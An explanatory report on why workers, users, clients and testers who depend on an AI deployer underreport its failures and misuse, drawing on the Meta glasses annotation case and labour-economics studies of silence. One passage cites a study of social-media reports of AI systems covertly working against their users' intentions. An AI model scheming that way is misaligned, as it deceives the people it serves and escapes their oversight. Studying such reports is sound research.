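# Why people who depend on an AI deployer underreport its failures and misuse

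## Who depends on an AI deployer and how they can report problems

Underreporting is the gap between the problems people see and the problems they tell anyone about. It matters for AI because outsiders can rarely watch a system at work, so regulators, researchers and the public learn of many faults only from people close to it. Many of those people need something from the organisation that runs the system, such as a wage, an account, a contract or permission to test, and that can give them a reason to keep quiet.

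In early 2026, workers in Nairobi were labelling video from Meta's Ray-Ban AI glasses for Sama, a contractor that annotated footage to train Meta's AI models. Some clips showed people undressing or using the toilet. Software should have made the faces unrecognisable, but workers said it did not do so reliably, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. They also had a reason not to report the problem. "If you start asking questions, you are gone," one of them told two Swedish newspapers, according to SAN's *You're not the only one seeing what you record*.

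The newspapers published their investigation in February. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. By November Sama was liquidating, according to a letter to its creditors reported in Perrigo (2026), *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. This sequence does not prove that Meta was punishing anyone, but annotators at other firms could still conclude from it that speaking up would put their jobs at risk.

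### What the terms mean

A *deployer* is the organisation that runs an AI system and controls who may use it, on what terms, and what the public learns about it. The deployer may also have built the system. For example, Meta deploys the AI in its glasses.

A *failure* is an AI system doing something harmful, wrong or unintended, whether or not damage results. A face left visible is a failure even if nobody in Nairobi recognised it. *Misuse* is a deployer, its staff or its customers using a system in a way that harms people or breaks rules. A wearer who secretly films a stranger misuses the glasses. A lawsuit described by Fortune (2026) alleges that Meta trained its models on users' footage while presenting the glasses as designed for privacy, which, if true, would be misuse by the deployer.

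A *dependent person* is someone who would lose something valuable if their relationship with the deployer ended or soured. The relationship can run through a middleman. For example, Sama employed annotators and needed Meta's business, so its managers would have risked their own jobs by passing on a complaint that annoyed Meta.

*Voice* means reporting a problem to someone who could act on it, so complaining to a colleague usually doesn't count. *Silence* means knowingly withholding that information. *Retaliation* is any penalty for reporting, from dismissal or a closed account to worse assignments and lost trust. The milder penalties are hard to prove and therefore hard to rule out in advance.

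People sometimes file no report because they noticed nothing wrong. In the survey for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most users of generative AI recalled a good experience with it and most recalled no bad one. For some uses, the risks that participants raised most often did not overlap with the harms that had actually occurred. A user who recalls nothing bad may have had a system that worked, or may have believed a wrong answer.

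Other people notice a problem but don't report it, for reasons unrelated to how the deployer might react. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a proposal for collecting users' reports on AI systems, acknowledges that people may not file a report if filing is a burden or if they have never heard of the option. A shorter form would get reports from people put off by the burden, but it wouldn't help an annotator who expects to lose their job for reporting.

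*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on the social network X about AI systems covertly working against their users' intentions. It notes that some users never post what they saw, that less technical users may not recognise it as important, and that professional developers may be unable or unwilling to share transcripts because of confidentiality. Only the developers' case clearly involves dependence, and the posts alone can't show how many reports were lost for each reason.

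### Who depends, and on what

Employees and contractors of the deployer usually see the most of its failures and misuse. If they report a problem, they can lose wages, a reference, and sometimes unvested shares in the company. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by Movchan Agency that asked AI workers why they had kept quiet about a concern. Fear of an industry blacklist came up in 42% of answers and fear of losing equity in 40%. A commercial agency's survey is weak evidence of how common these fears are, but better evidence of what workers fear. A blacklist would be worse than dismissal because it would also hurt the worker's chances with other employers.

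For staff who use an AI system that their employer bought, the deployer is the employer, not the software company. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in which an AI alert flagged possible sepsis in an elderly patient, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter and refused, fearing that the fluid would end up in the patient's lungs. A physician overheard and ordered a different treatment. Hart's objection at first came across as defiance, and might have continued to if the physician had not been in earshot. Day to day, such staff more often risk their standing with colleagues and managers than their jobs. They may also be blamed for the mistakes they report. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) finds that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without any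 guidance on who is responsible when a tool errs.

Many consumers are less dependent on the deployer. Someone who tried a chatbot twice, for example, can stop using it. But others have years of conversations and files in an account that the deployer can close. A consumer who reports what a system produced may also have to show what they typed to get it, which is awkward if the request broke the terms of use.

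Business clients have built products or routines on a deployer's system. If they report a fault, they risk losing the contract, their price or early access to new versions, and admitting the fault may alarm their own customers. A hospital that licenses a sepsis model is both a client of the vendor and the deployer its nurses answer to. The nurses depend on the hospital and the hospital depends on the vendor, so a nurse's observation has to pass through both relationships before it reaches the people who could repair the model.

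Outside testers, such as academic researchers and security specialists, look for faults on purpose. They need accounts, and they often need permission too, because a deployer can treat probing as a breach of its terms. Testers may lose the access they need for their next project if the deployer dislikes their findings.

People judged by an AI system, such as job applicants, tenants or workers facing layoffs, usually did not choose the system and may not know it exists. They depend on the organisation for the decision, and an applicant may also worry that complaining will hurt the next application. Once a decision has gone against them, they have less to lose by complaining. Channels Television's *Meta Employees Allege Discriminatory AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026) reports that 26 Meta employees went to court over layoffs they say were discriminatory and driven by AI. Meta says the claims lack merit.

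People close to an AI system often both know what it does and depend on its deployer. The lawsuit over Meta's glasses also covers bystanders whom wearers recorded. They don't depend on Meta, so they can complain freely, but they just see a stranger in glasses. Only the annotators saw where the footage went and whether the software had hidden the faces.

### Where each of them can report

A *reporting channel* is any way to report a problem, such as a feedback button, a manager, a hotline, a regulator or a public database. The channel that is easiest to reach usually belongs to the organisation that the person reporting depends on.

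| Who | Nearest channel | Who controls it | Channels beyond the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and contractors | Manager, internal hotline | The deployer, or a contractor that needs its business | Regulator, court, press |
| Staff using an employer's AI | Supervisor, internal incident system | The employer | Union, professional body, regulator |
| Consumers | Feedback button, support desk | The deployer | Consumer agency, social media, public incident database |
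| Business clients | Account manager, technical support | The deployer | Regulator, court |
| Outside testers | Disclosure inbox, bug-bounty scheme | The deployer | Publication, public database of flaws |
| People judged by a system | Appeal or human-resources desk | The organisation that made the decision | Court, equality or data-protection agency |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that not all model developers give users or the public a way to report harm, and that existing forms don't always capture what happened. The paper also cites a European Commission poll on consumer products in general, in which 81% of people who had a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, most of their complaints go to a company that decides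 what to do with them.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides reporting to outside bodies into three types, according to who reports. Under mandatory reporting, organisations must tell an authority about certain incidents. Under voluntary reporting, individuals and groups may report incidents, usually to a government agency or professional body. Citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdogs. A legal duty to report doesn't solve underreporting by people who depend on a company, because the company can report only what its own staff, users and clients tell it.

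In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, extended its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Health providers can now report these errors to a body that neither employs their staff nor sells the software. But an outside channel does not necessarily remove the fear of reprisal, which persisted even where reports were anonymous in the older industries that Wei and Heim reviewed.

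### From a failure to a public record

Reporting a problem to a manager is a form of voice, but it doesn't make the problem public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route to a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, and an incident must pass all six to appear there.

1. **Detection.** The harm happens and someone is able to detect it.
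2. **Attribution.** Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure.
3. **Recording.** Someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure.** The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture.** A database picks up the report.
6. **Scope.** The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Dependence most clearly affects whether people disclose a problem. The annotators had already detected the fault in the face software and recognized it as one, so they only had to decide whether to report it. Mengesha and colleagues include incentives against disclosure among the biases in the funnel, and they consider harms that come with such incentives among the least likely to reach a database.

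Dependence on the deployer can also interfere before a person decides whether to report a problem. Problems are often recorded on the deployer's own systems, so the person may have no copy to show anyone, and making one could be grounds for dismissal. People are less likely to attribute a failure to the AI when it is easier to blame human error, as it may be for a nurse who doesn't know whether the hospital will hold her or the tool responsible. Workers who have learned not to ask questions also have little reason to look closely enough to detect problems, although none of these sources measures that effect.

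Dependence on a deployer also indirectly affects which failures public databases record. The two best-known databases rely mainly on news. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically sorts clusters of news articles. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from volunteers, most of whom read about an incident and send in the article. So a failure normally has to reach the press before these databases record it, and talking to the press is about the riskiest way for a dependent person to speak up.

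A complaint that stays inside the organisation may leave no public record even if it works. At UC Davis Health in California, nurses questioned a chest-worn sensor whose alerts they found vague. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, told Scientific American that managers saw the nurses who questioned it as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after piloting it for about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Without the magazine article, neither database would have had anything to collect.

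The glasses case did get through all six filters. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026) covers the private footage, the working conditions and the layoffs, but leaves out the faulty face software. According to the summary, more than 1,100 workers reported what they had seen. About that many lost their jobs, and the press investigation relied partly on interviews with workers at Sama, so the summary probably confuses the workers who spoke out with everyone who lost their job as a result.

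Scope is the only filter in which the dependent person plays no part, because the database's editors or software apply the definition to the reports received.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. Hirschman argued that their two basic options are to leave, which he called exit, and to stay and complain in the hope of improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, leads people to put off leaving and makes them more likely to complain first.

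Exit and voice affect each other in two ways. When leaving is easy, people may leave without complaining, and the organisation loses the critics who would have told it what was wrong. But a complaint also carries more weight when the organisation knows that the person could leave. For someone who depends on a deployer, leaving is hard. The first effect suggests that this person should complain more than others, having no other remedy. The second suggests that the complaint will have little force, and that the deployer can answer it with a penalty that would matter little to a customer with alternatives. Hirschman's original pair of responses has no separate place for the member who stays and says nothing. Later versions of the model added this response and called it neglect, although the term describes an indifferent customer better than a frightened employee.

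## How dependence raises the threshold for reporting

A person's *reporting threshold* is how serious a problem must be before they report it. Dependence can raise that threshold, so that people report only the worst problems they see. For example, a frightened employee may ignore a minor fault but still report a dangerous one.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose people weigh what a report could gain them against what it could cost them. They would then report a problem when

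p · B > r · (W − U) + c

On the left, p is the chance that the report leads to a remedy, and B is what the remedy would be worth to the person. On the right, r is the chance of retaliation, W is the value of the relationship with the deployer, and U is the *outside option*, the best alternative the person would have if the relationship ended. W − U is what the person stands to lose, so it measures dependence. The effort of reporting is c.

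Suppose an annotator thinks a report has a 20% chance of getting a fault fixed and a 10% chance of getting them fired, and counts the effort of reporting as a loss of 1 unit. If another firm nearby is hiring, being fired might mean a loss of only 10 units. The expected loss from reporting is then 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2, so the annotator reports if the fix is worth more than 10, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. If nobody else is hiring, being fired might mean a loss of 40. The expected loss rises to 5, and the fix must be worth more than 25. The annotator now keeps quiet about every problem worth between 10 and 25 to fix, although the faults and the employer are the same.

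Each extra unit of dependence raises the required B by r ÷ p, which is 0.5 in this example. If the chance of a remedy fell from 20% to 10%, the required values would double, to 20 and 50. If there were no chance of retaliation, dependence would not raise the threshold. So dependence discourages reporting most when retaliation is likely and a remedy is unlikely.

This rule is a simplification. People guess at p and r rather than calculate them, and some report out of duty even when they expect to lose by it. Retaliation is often milder than ending the relationship. Severity also affects more than B, since a serious problem may be easier to prove. But the rule makes a testable prediction that if people's outside options get worse and nothing else changes, they should report only more serious problems.

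### Harassment complaints as a test

The best test comes from sexual harassment in American workplaces. In anonymous surveys, at least 1 in 28 workers say they experienced it in the past year, but only 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. That is about one charge for every 390 people who report harassment in surveys, although many of their experiences would not meet the legal standard.

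Dahl and Knepper (2022) proposed in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* that the threat of being fired is part of the reason. The American Economic Review published a revised version in March 2026.

Their model is a more detailed form of the decision rule. A worker who stays silent keeps the wage and endures the harassment. A worker who reports it may get compensation and an end to the harassment, which is more likely when the harassment is more severe. But the employer may also fire the worker, who then either finds a new job or lives on unemployment benefit. The worker's outside option is the average of the new wage and the benefit, weighted by the chance of finding work.

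Suppose the current job pays 100, a new one would pay 90 and the benefit is 40. With an 80% chance of finding work, the outside option is worth 80 and the worker's expected loss is 20. If a recession cuts that chance to 50%, the outside option falls to 65 and the expected loss rises to 35. If the state also halves the benefit to 20, the expected loss rises to 45. Higher unemployment and lower benefits should therefore both raise the reporting threshold. Dahl and Knepper tested both predictions.

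In *Why is Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, the online appendix to the published article, Dahl and Knepper split the decision to report harassment into two stages. The worker first decides whether to complain, then sees whether the employer retaliates and decides whether to file a charge with the EEOC. Fear of unemployment can stop the worker at either stage. But if the employer has already fired the worker, the worker has no job left to protect, so the unemployment rate no longer affects the decision to file.

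### Why more serious reports can mean more silence

Workers who don't report problems leave no record, so Dahl and Knepper looked for signs of underreporting in the charges that other workers filed. They measured *selectivity*, the share of filed reports that prove serious.

Suppose there are 100 failures with severities from 1 to 100, and the 20 above 80 count as serious. If people report everything above 60, they file 40 reports, half of them serious. If their threshold rises to 70, they file 30 reports, which still include all 20 serious failures, so the serious share rises to 67%. The average report is more serious because people have stopped reporting some of the less severe failures.

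Selectivity would rise in the same way if someone fixed the ten failures with severities from 61 to 70. There would again be 30 reports, 20 of them serious, but nobody would be withholding reports. A rise in selectivity therefore indicates that people are withholding reports only if the underlying problems have not changed.

Raising the threshold also stops increasing the share of reports that are serious once that share reaches 100%. If the threshold rose to 90, people would file ten reports, all of them serious, and ten other serious failures would go unreported.

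Dahl and Knepper counted a harassment charge as serious if the EEOC recorded it as having merit. The agency does so when the employer settles, when the worker withdraws the charge after receiving benefits, or when an investigation finds reasonable cause. About a quarter of sexual harassment charges meet this test. The measure is reliable only if the agency applies the same standard whether the economy is strong or weak.

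It also requires an identifying assumption, the condition that lets economists read a correlation as cause and effect. Here, the assumption is that the severity of harassment does not change with workers' outside options, except where employers respond to workers' reluctance to report. An employer who knows that staff are afraid to complain may tolerate worse behaviour, which also raises the share of charges with merit. Dahl and Knepper acknowledge that their data cannot separate this effect from workers becoming more selective. Both effects start with a higher threshold for reporting, so a rise in the share is still evidence of a higher threshold, but the size of the rise does not show how many workers kept quiet.

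### What happened when workers' alternatives got worse

The published analysis covers about three times as many charges as the 2022 draft. Some of its results are smaller, and one has changed direction.

| | 2022 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment charges | 62,522, from 2000 to 2016 | 194,879, from 1995 to 2016 |
| Change in the share with merit for each extra percentage point of unemployment | Up 0.5% to 1.0% | Up 0.3% |
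| Change in the number of charges for each extra point of unemployment | Up 0.7% to 0.8% | Down 0.8% to 1.7%, but imprecise |
| Change in the share with merit after North Carolina cut benefits | Up 7.0 points, or 33% | Up 6.7 points, or 32% |

Unemployment has a small effect. In the published version, each extra percentage point of unemployment in a county raises the share of charges with merit by 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 25.5%. National unemployment rose by 5.5 points in the Great Recession, which by this estimate would have raised the share to about 25.9%.

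When Dahl and Knepper compared industries within states, the effect was 0.5% for each percentage point of unemployment. But when they also accounted for estimated layoffs, over a slightly shorter period, it fell to 0.2% and could have been due to chance. Recessions change who is employed and how many people have just lost their jobs, and those changes are hard to separate from fear.

The number of charges gives some support to the fear explanation. Charges that involved neither a firing nor retaliation fell by almost 5% for each extra percentage point of unemployment, while the rest fell by only about 1%. People who still have a job to lose are more likely to file the first kind. But some charges may have moved from the first group to the second, because employers lose less by retaliating when replacements are easy to find.

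North Carolina's cuts to unemployment benefits are a cleaner test. In July 2013, to rescue its unemployment fund, the state cut the maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20, so the most a person could draw from the state fell from about $14,000 to $7,000. It also tightened eligibility, and its residents lost access to up to 47 further weeks of federal benefits. One problem with using recessions as a test is that a struggling firm may defend itself badly against harassment charges. The North Carolina test avoids this problem because the cuts didn't make charges harder for employers to fight.

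Before North Carolina cut benefits, 21% of sexual harassment charges there had merit. Afterwards, that share rose by 6.7 percentage points relative to other Southern states that had not cut benefits. This result would hold unless the gap between North Carolina's trend and the trend elsewhere had changed by about 5 points from one year to the next for some unrelated reason. Six other states made smaller cuts, and Dahl and Knepper estimate that the share with merit rose there too, by between 2 and 7 points.

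The number of missing reports is harder to estimate. In the draft, Dahl and Knepper inferred it from the rise in the share of charges with merit. Workers in North Carolina filed 778 charges after the cut, and 192 had merit. Bringing the share with merit back down by 7 points would have taken 307 more charges, even if none of those had merit. On that basis, about 28% of charges were never filed.

But a 28% drop should show up in the number of charges filed. The published estimate is a fall of only 2%, and its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 16%. Either harassment became common or severe enough to replace many of the missing charges, which is consistent with the model, or something else caused part of the rise in merit. The North Carolina result is good evidence that weaker alternatives made workers more selective, but the 28% figure is much less certain.

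Dahl and Knepper also compared formal charges with Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace", which a worker can make without the employer knowing. Between 2004 and 2016, when the national unemployment rate was 10% higher (5.5% instead of 5%, for example), searches were about 12% higher and charges only about 1% higher. If searches track how much harassment happens, much of the increase in harassment during the Great Recession was never reported to the EEOC. That assumption is very uncertain, because a manager preparing a training course might type the same words. A single national series also cannot show whether the people searching were the ones who did not report.

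### Accidents that workers can hide

Accident statistics avoid one weakness of the harassment data, because workers can hide some accidents but not others. *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) gives the example of a worker who stumbles with a heavy load and strains his back. If he cannot go on working, he has to report it. If he can, he may worry that reporting the accident will put him among the first to be laid off, and he has more reason to worry when jobs are scarce. A death gets reported whatever the state of the economy.

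Two economists compared accident and unemployment rates in 16 rich countries. When a country's unemployment rate rose by a tenth, reported non-fatal accidents fell by about 3%, but fatal accidents barely changed. If recessions had made workplaces safer, deaths should have fallen too.

They also tested other explanations. In a recession, firms hire fewer inexperienced workers and people work shorter hours, both of which could prevent accidents. Neither the change in employment nor the number of hours worked had a significant effect on accident rates.

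Workplace deaths are rare, so small changes in their number are hard to detect. Of the 115,000 workplace accidents Belgium recorded in 1990, 106 were fatal. Minor accidents could also have causes that seldom kill anyone. Records of individual workers in Austria help with these problems. *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) found that workers who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later. Workers were also less likely to report a moderate accident when they thought their firm was likely to dismiss people. This is consistent with a higher threshold for reporting, which would remove moderate accidents from the statistics before severe ones.

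### Complaints under the threat of deportation

Some workers who report hazards could lose more than a job. In 2011, warehouse workers in California complained to the state's safety agency about dangerous heat and other hazards. They then said their bosses were threatening to call the immigration authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

*Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) measures how this kind of fear affects complaints. Grittner and Johnson studied Secure Communities, a programme that required local agencies to send the federal immigration service the fingerprints of people they arrested. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013. Grittner and Johnson compared safety complaints before and after each county joined, and between industries with more and fewer Hispanic workers, who are more likely than others to be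 undocumented or to live with someone who is.

The programme cut complaints to the federal safety agency by at least 18% in an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. Serious injuries, measured by the inspections they triggered, rose by at least 16% on the same comparison. The safety agency was independent of the immigration service, but workers had reason to doubt that this would protect them. In 2005, immigration agents in North Carolina had posed as safety officials, called construction workers to a compulsory safety meeting, and arrested those without papers.

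In terms of the decision rule, the programme mainly raised r, the chance that contact with the authorities would end badly. For the people affected, W − U included their life in the country, so even a small increase in r could outweigh the benefit of a safer workplace.

Injuries rose while complaints fell, so complaint numbers can be misleading as a measure of safety. Inspectors also found more safety violations in workplaces with more Hispanic workers. A later version of the study, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021), concludes that the most likely explanation is that employers put less effort into safety once workers became less willing to complain. Underreporting can therefore make the unreported problems worse.

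### When dependence makes people complain more

Hirschman's theory, by contrast, suggests that people who cannot leave should complain more. A remedy is worth more to someone who is stuck with a problem, so dependence can raise B as well as W − U in the decision rule.

Suppose a fault does a person 2 units of harm a month. A remedy would be worth 8 units to someone who plans to leave in four months and 40 to someone who is stuck for 20 months. In the annotator example, the threshold for reporting was 10 for a person with good alternatives and 25 for a person with poor ones. The person about to leave therefore says nothing, while the person who is stuck reports the fault, because dependence has raised the value of a remedy by more than it has raised the threshold.

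The result changes if the chance of retaliation is 40% instead of 10%. The person who is stuck would then need a remedy worth more than 85, and would keep quiet. In general, dependence leads to more complaints when p times the increase in B is greater than r times the increase in W − U.

This explains why a customer may react differently from an employee. A customer with years of files on one service faces high *switching costs*, the money and effort needed to move to another. A company has little reason to punish a paying customer for reporting a bug, so r is close to zero and switching costs mostly make a remedy more valuable. Such a customer is therefore likely to complain more than one who could easily leave. But if such customers expect the company to ignore their complaints because they are unlikely to leave, p falls and the threshold rises.

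Some of the American data fit Hirschman's prediction better than the prediction of silence. Dahl and Knepper also analysed charges of other kinds of discrimination, excluding harassment. When they compared local labour markets, these charges rose by about 2% for each extra percentage point of unemployment, and the share with merit stayed the same. When they compared industries within states, the charges fell by about 1%. The evidence is mixed, but it shows that weaker job prospects do not suppress every kind of complaint.

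One likely reason is that many people who complain in a recession have already lost their jobs. The employer has nothing left to take from them, and compensation matters more to them because new work is hard to find. Even among sexual harassment charges, about six in ten involved a firing. An outside agency may therefore hear mostly from people who no longer depend on the employer, sometimes long after the problem began.

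Grittner and Johnson found that Secure Communities had no effect on complaints or injuries where a union represented the workers, which they attribute to unions' ability to help workers file anonymously. These workers still needed their jobs, but an employer who does not know who complained cannot easily retaliate. Laws can also reduce the risk of retaliation. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially in states that banned retaliatory firing.

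Legal protection for speaking up may work best for people who can also leave. In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Bozos and colleagues studied state laws that restrict lawsuits meant to silence critics. Workplace injuries fell after states adopted these laws, and they fell further in industries where workers change jobs more easily. This supports Hirschman's point that the ability to leave strengthens a complaint. But injury rates measure speaking up only indirectly, and those industries may differ in other ways.

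Being stuck makes a remedy more valuable to people whom the problem hurts, but it adds much less value for people who see the problem hurting someone else. Even when a problem affects a whole workplace, Grittner and Johnson note, each worker may leave the complaint to others, because the person who complains takes the risk and everyone benefits. The annotators of the footage from Meta's glasses had even less to gain personally from a fix to the face software, because most of the benefit would have gone to people they would never meet.

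Dependence should make people more likely to complain when a fault keeps hurting them and the deployer has little reason or ability to punish them. It should make them stay silent when the harm falls on others and the deployer can identify whoever reports it and cut them off.

### What carries over to AI jobs, accounts and contracts

None of these studies measured AI jobs, accounts or contracts. The findings apply most directly to jobs, because AI workers also depend on wages they could lose. But their outside options differ widely. A sought-after researcher may have another offer within weeks, which should lower the threshold for reporting, unless unvested shares make the current job worth much more or a blacklist would block other offers. An annotator in a city with few similar employers has weaker outside options.

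How much a user loses when an account is closed depends on how good the rival services are and how hard it is to switch to one. Most casual users could switch in minutes, so fear of losing the account does little to explain why they don't report problems. A developer whose product runs on one company's model has more to fear, because a closed account could stop the product from working.

A business client that suffers from a fault every day has a strong reason to tell the deployer, which has a reason to keep the client happy. Telling a regulator or a newspaper instead would put the contract at greater risk and might not get the fault fixed any sooner. Dependence could therefore increase business clients' private complaints while reducing their public ones. This is a hypothesis based on the decision rule.

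Researchers could adapt Dahl and Knepper's method to test whether dependence on an AI deployer raises the threshold for reporting. They could look for a change in users' alternatives that is unrelated to how well the AI system works, such as a rival service shutting down or a new law making it easier to move data between providers. They could then see whether users reported fewer but more serious problems when leaving became harder.

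Selectivity would be harder to interpret for AI than for harassment. The EEOC judges every charge, whoever the employer is, but AI deployers mostly sort their own reports by their own standards. Deployers also update their systems often, and an update that removed minor faults would raise the share of reports that are serious even if nobody had become more afraid to report, as with the ten repaired failures in the example above.

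Surveys could avoid this problem by asking the same people what they saw and what they reported. Such evidence is scarce even for ordinary labour law. According to *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026), which surveyed retail and food workers about both violations and complaints, very little is known about how one leads to the other. A similar survey of annotators or developers could also ask how easily they could find another job or supplier.

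Researchers could also study faults that leave a record whether or not anyone complains, as fatal accidents do. When an AI service goes down, the deployer's logs show which clients lost access and for how long. Researchers with those logs could compare how often clients with and without good alternatives complained about the same outage.

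## Fear of retaliation and the belief that nothing will change

In the decision rule, r is the chance of retaliation and p is the chance that a report leads to a remedy. People who see a problem have to guess both numbers, often from a few incidents that happened to someone else.

### Where the guesses come from

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about times when they had kept a concern from their bosses. One woman at a financial services firm knew that someone else had already raised her concern and that the boss had replied, "you got what you deserved." From that exchange between two other people, she concluded that complaining would get her nowhere and would make people think badly of her.

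*Silenced by Fear* (Kish-Gephart et al., 2009) argues that people probably learn to fear speaking up more often from other people's experiences than from their own. If so, an employer who punishes one person can silence everyone who hears about it. Fewer people may hear when a complaint leads to a remedy. A nurse at UC Davis Health who heard only the hospital's stated reason for dropping the sensor would not have learned that complaining might work.

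Supervisors affect how likely employees think it is that they will face retaliation and that a report will change anything. Employees speak up less after a supervisor has been hostile, according to *The Bridge*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, while trust makes speaking up seem less risky. Dalhousie University's *Silence speaks volumes* (2024) explains that depression and anxiety tend to make work seem more threatening and less meaningful. They could therefore make someone think retaliation is more likely and change less likely, even if their employer has done nothing unusual.

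Some guesses about what will happen if people speak up are closer to rules that they follow without checking. Detert and Edmondson (2011) began *Implicit Voice Theories* with interviews at a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company. They followed rules such as never embarrassing the boss in public, going over the boss's head, or raising a problem without solid data or a solution. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, a summary for managers, notes that this reluctance did not always feel like intense fear.

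Someone who always obeys such a rule never finds out whether it is true. The rule about solid data could make AI failures especially hard to report, because a model may give a harmful answer once and a harmless one when the person tries to reproduce the harmful one.

### How a whole workplace goes quiet

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) proposed how a whole workforce can come to withhold the same information. Managers who dislike bad news, or who assume that staff care only about themselves, tend to keep decisions at the top and give staff few ways to respond. Staff notice this, compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. New employees learn this belief from colleagues. The managers then hear few complaints, which they can mistake for a sign that little is wrong.

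The evidence for the separate steps of this theory is uneven. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, by the same two researchers, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the lack of encouragement stopped anyone from reporting a problem.

A shared belief that reporting is dangerous or pointless is hard to correct, because if nobody reports anything, nobody sees a report succeed or go unpunished. The annotator in Nairobi expected anyone who asked questions to lose their job, and colleagues who shared that belief had no safe way to test it.

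Silence can also make the problem worse. In *Suffering in silence*, Kiewitz, Restubog and colleagues studied employees with abusive supervisors at several points in time. Their results fitted a cycle in which abuse frightens employees into silence, and the silence leads to more abuse. But the studies relied on employees' perceptions, so part of the apparent increase in abuse may come from frightened employees judging their supervisors more harshly.

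### What people expect to lose

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 people, 34 of whom had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. Twelve of the 40 feared being labeled a "troublemaker" or something similar, and 11 feared damaging a relationship. Ten thought that speaking up would make no difference. Nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight worried about upsetting someone else or getting them into trouble. Most gave more than one reason.

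The interviewees expected colleagues to stop trusting anyone labeled a troublemaker and to leave that person out of discussions. The person would then find it harder to get information and help, would do the job less well, and would miss promotions.

A mild penalty can deter people as much as a severe one if it is more likely. In the annotator example, a 10% chance of losing a job worth 40 units more than the alternative meant an expected loss of 4 units. A 40% chance of losing colleagues' goodwill, worth 10 units, has the same expected loss. A law against retaliatory firing would reduce only the risk of losing the job, because colleagues can withdraw goodwill without the employer doing anything.

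The interviews can't establish which reason is most common. The top four reasons differ by only three people, all the participants came from part-time management classes at one university, and they explained past decisions from memory. Milliken and colleagues suspect that such students like to see themselves as able to speak up, so the interviews may understate how often they kept quiet.

Memory may also make silence look more deliberate than it was. The decision rule describes someone who is only mildly afraid and has time to think. Psych Safety's summary of *Silenced by Fear* sets out what Kish Gephart and colleagues expect in other conditions:

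- **Intense fear and little time.** The person freezes without making a choice.
- **Intense fear with time to think, or mild fear with little time.** The person falls back on a ready-made belief that speaking up is dangerous.
- **Repeated episodes.** Silence becomes a habit that no longer needs fear to set it off.

Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to start intravenous fluids after an AI alert, had to object on the spot. A nurse who fills in an incident form at the end of a shift has more time to weigh the risks. The same nurse might therefore stay silent at the bedside and report the error later. This is an inference from the theory of Kish-Gephart and colleagues, who collected no new data for it. Their suggestion that people evolved to fear challenging superiors, much as they fear snakes, is even more speculative.

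### Whether fear or futility matters more

In 2001 the management researchers Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos distinguished two kinds of silence among employees who had suffered injustice at work. People in *quiescent* silence are afraid, but they remain unhappy about the problem and might speak if it became safer. *Acquiescent* silence is that of people who have given up. They expect nothing to change and may have stopped thinking about alternatives, so a promise of protection alone is unlikely to get them to speak.

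Knoll (2021) and collaborators in 33 countries asked 8,222 employees how often they had kept quiet for different reasons, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("very frequently"). Resignation, measured by statements such as "because nothing would have changed, anyway", averaged 3.53, and fear averaged 3.21. Resignation scored higher than fear in all 35 national or language samples except Denmark, Pakistan and Russia.

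The gap is small, and the samples did not represent their countries' workforces. People who often kept quiet out of fear also tended to keep quiet out of resignation, with a correlation of 0.63 within samples. That makes sense if managers who punish complaints also tend to ignore them. The motive with the highest average, 3.60, was protecting other people from embarrassment, hurt feelings or trouble, and the decision rule leaves it out.

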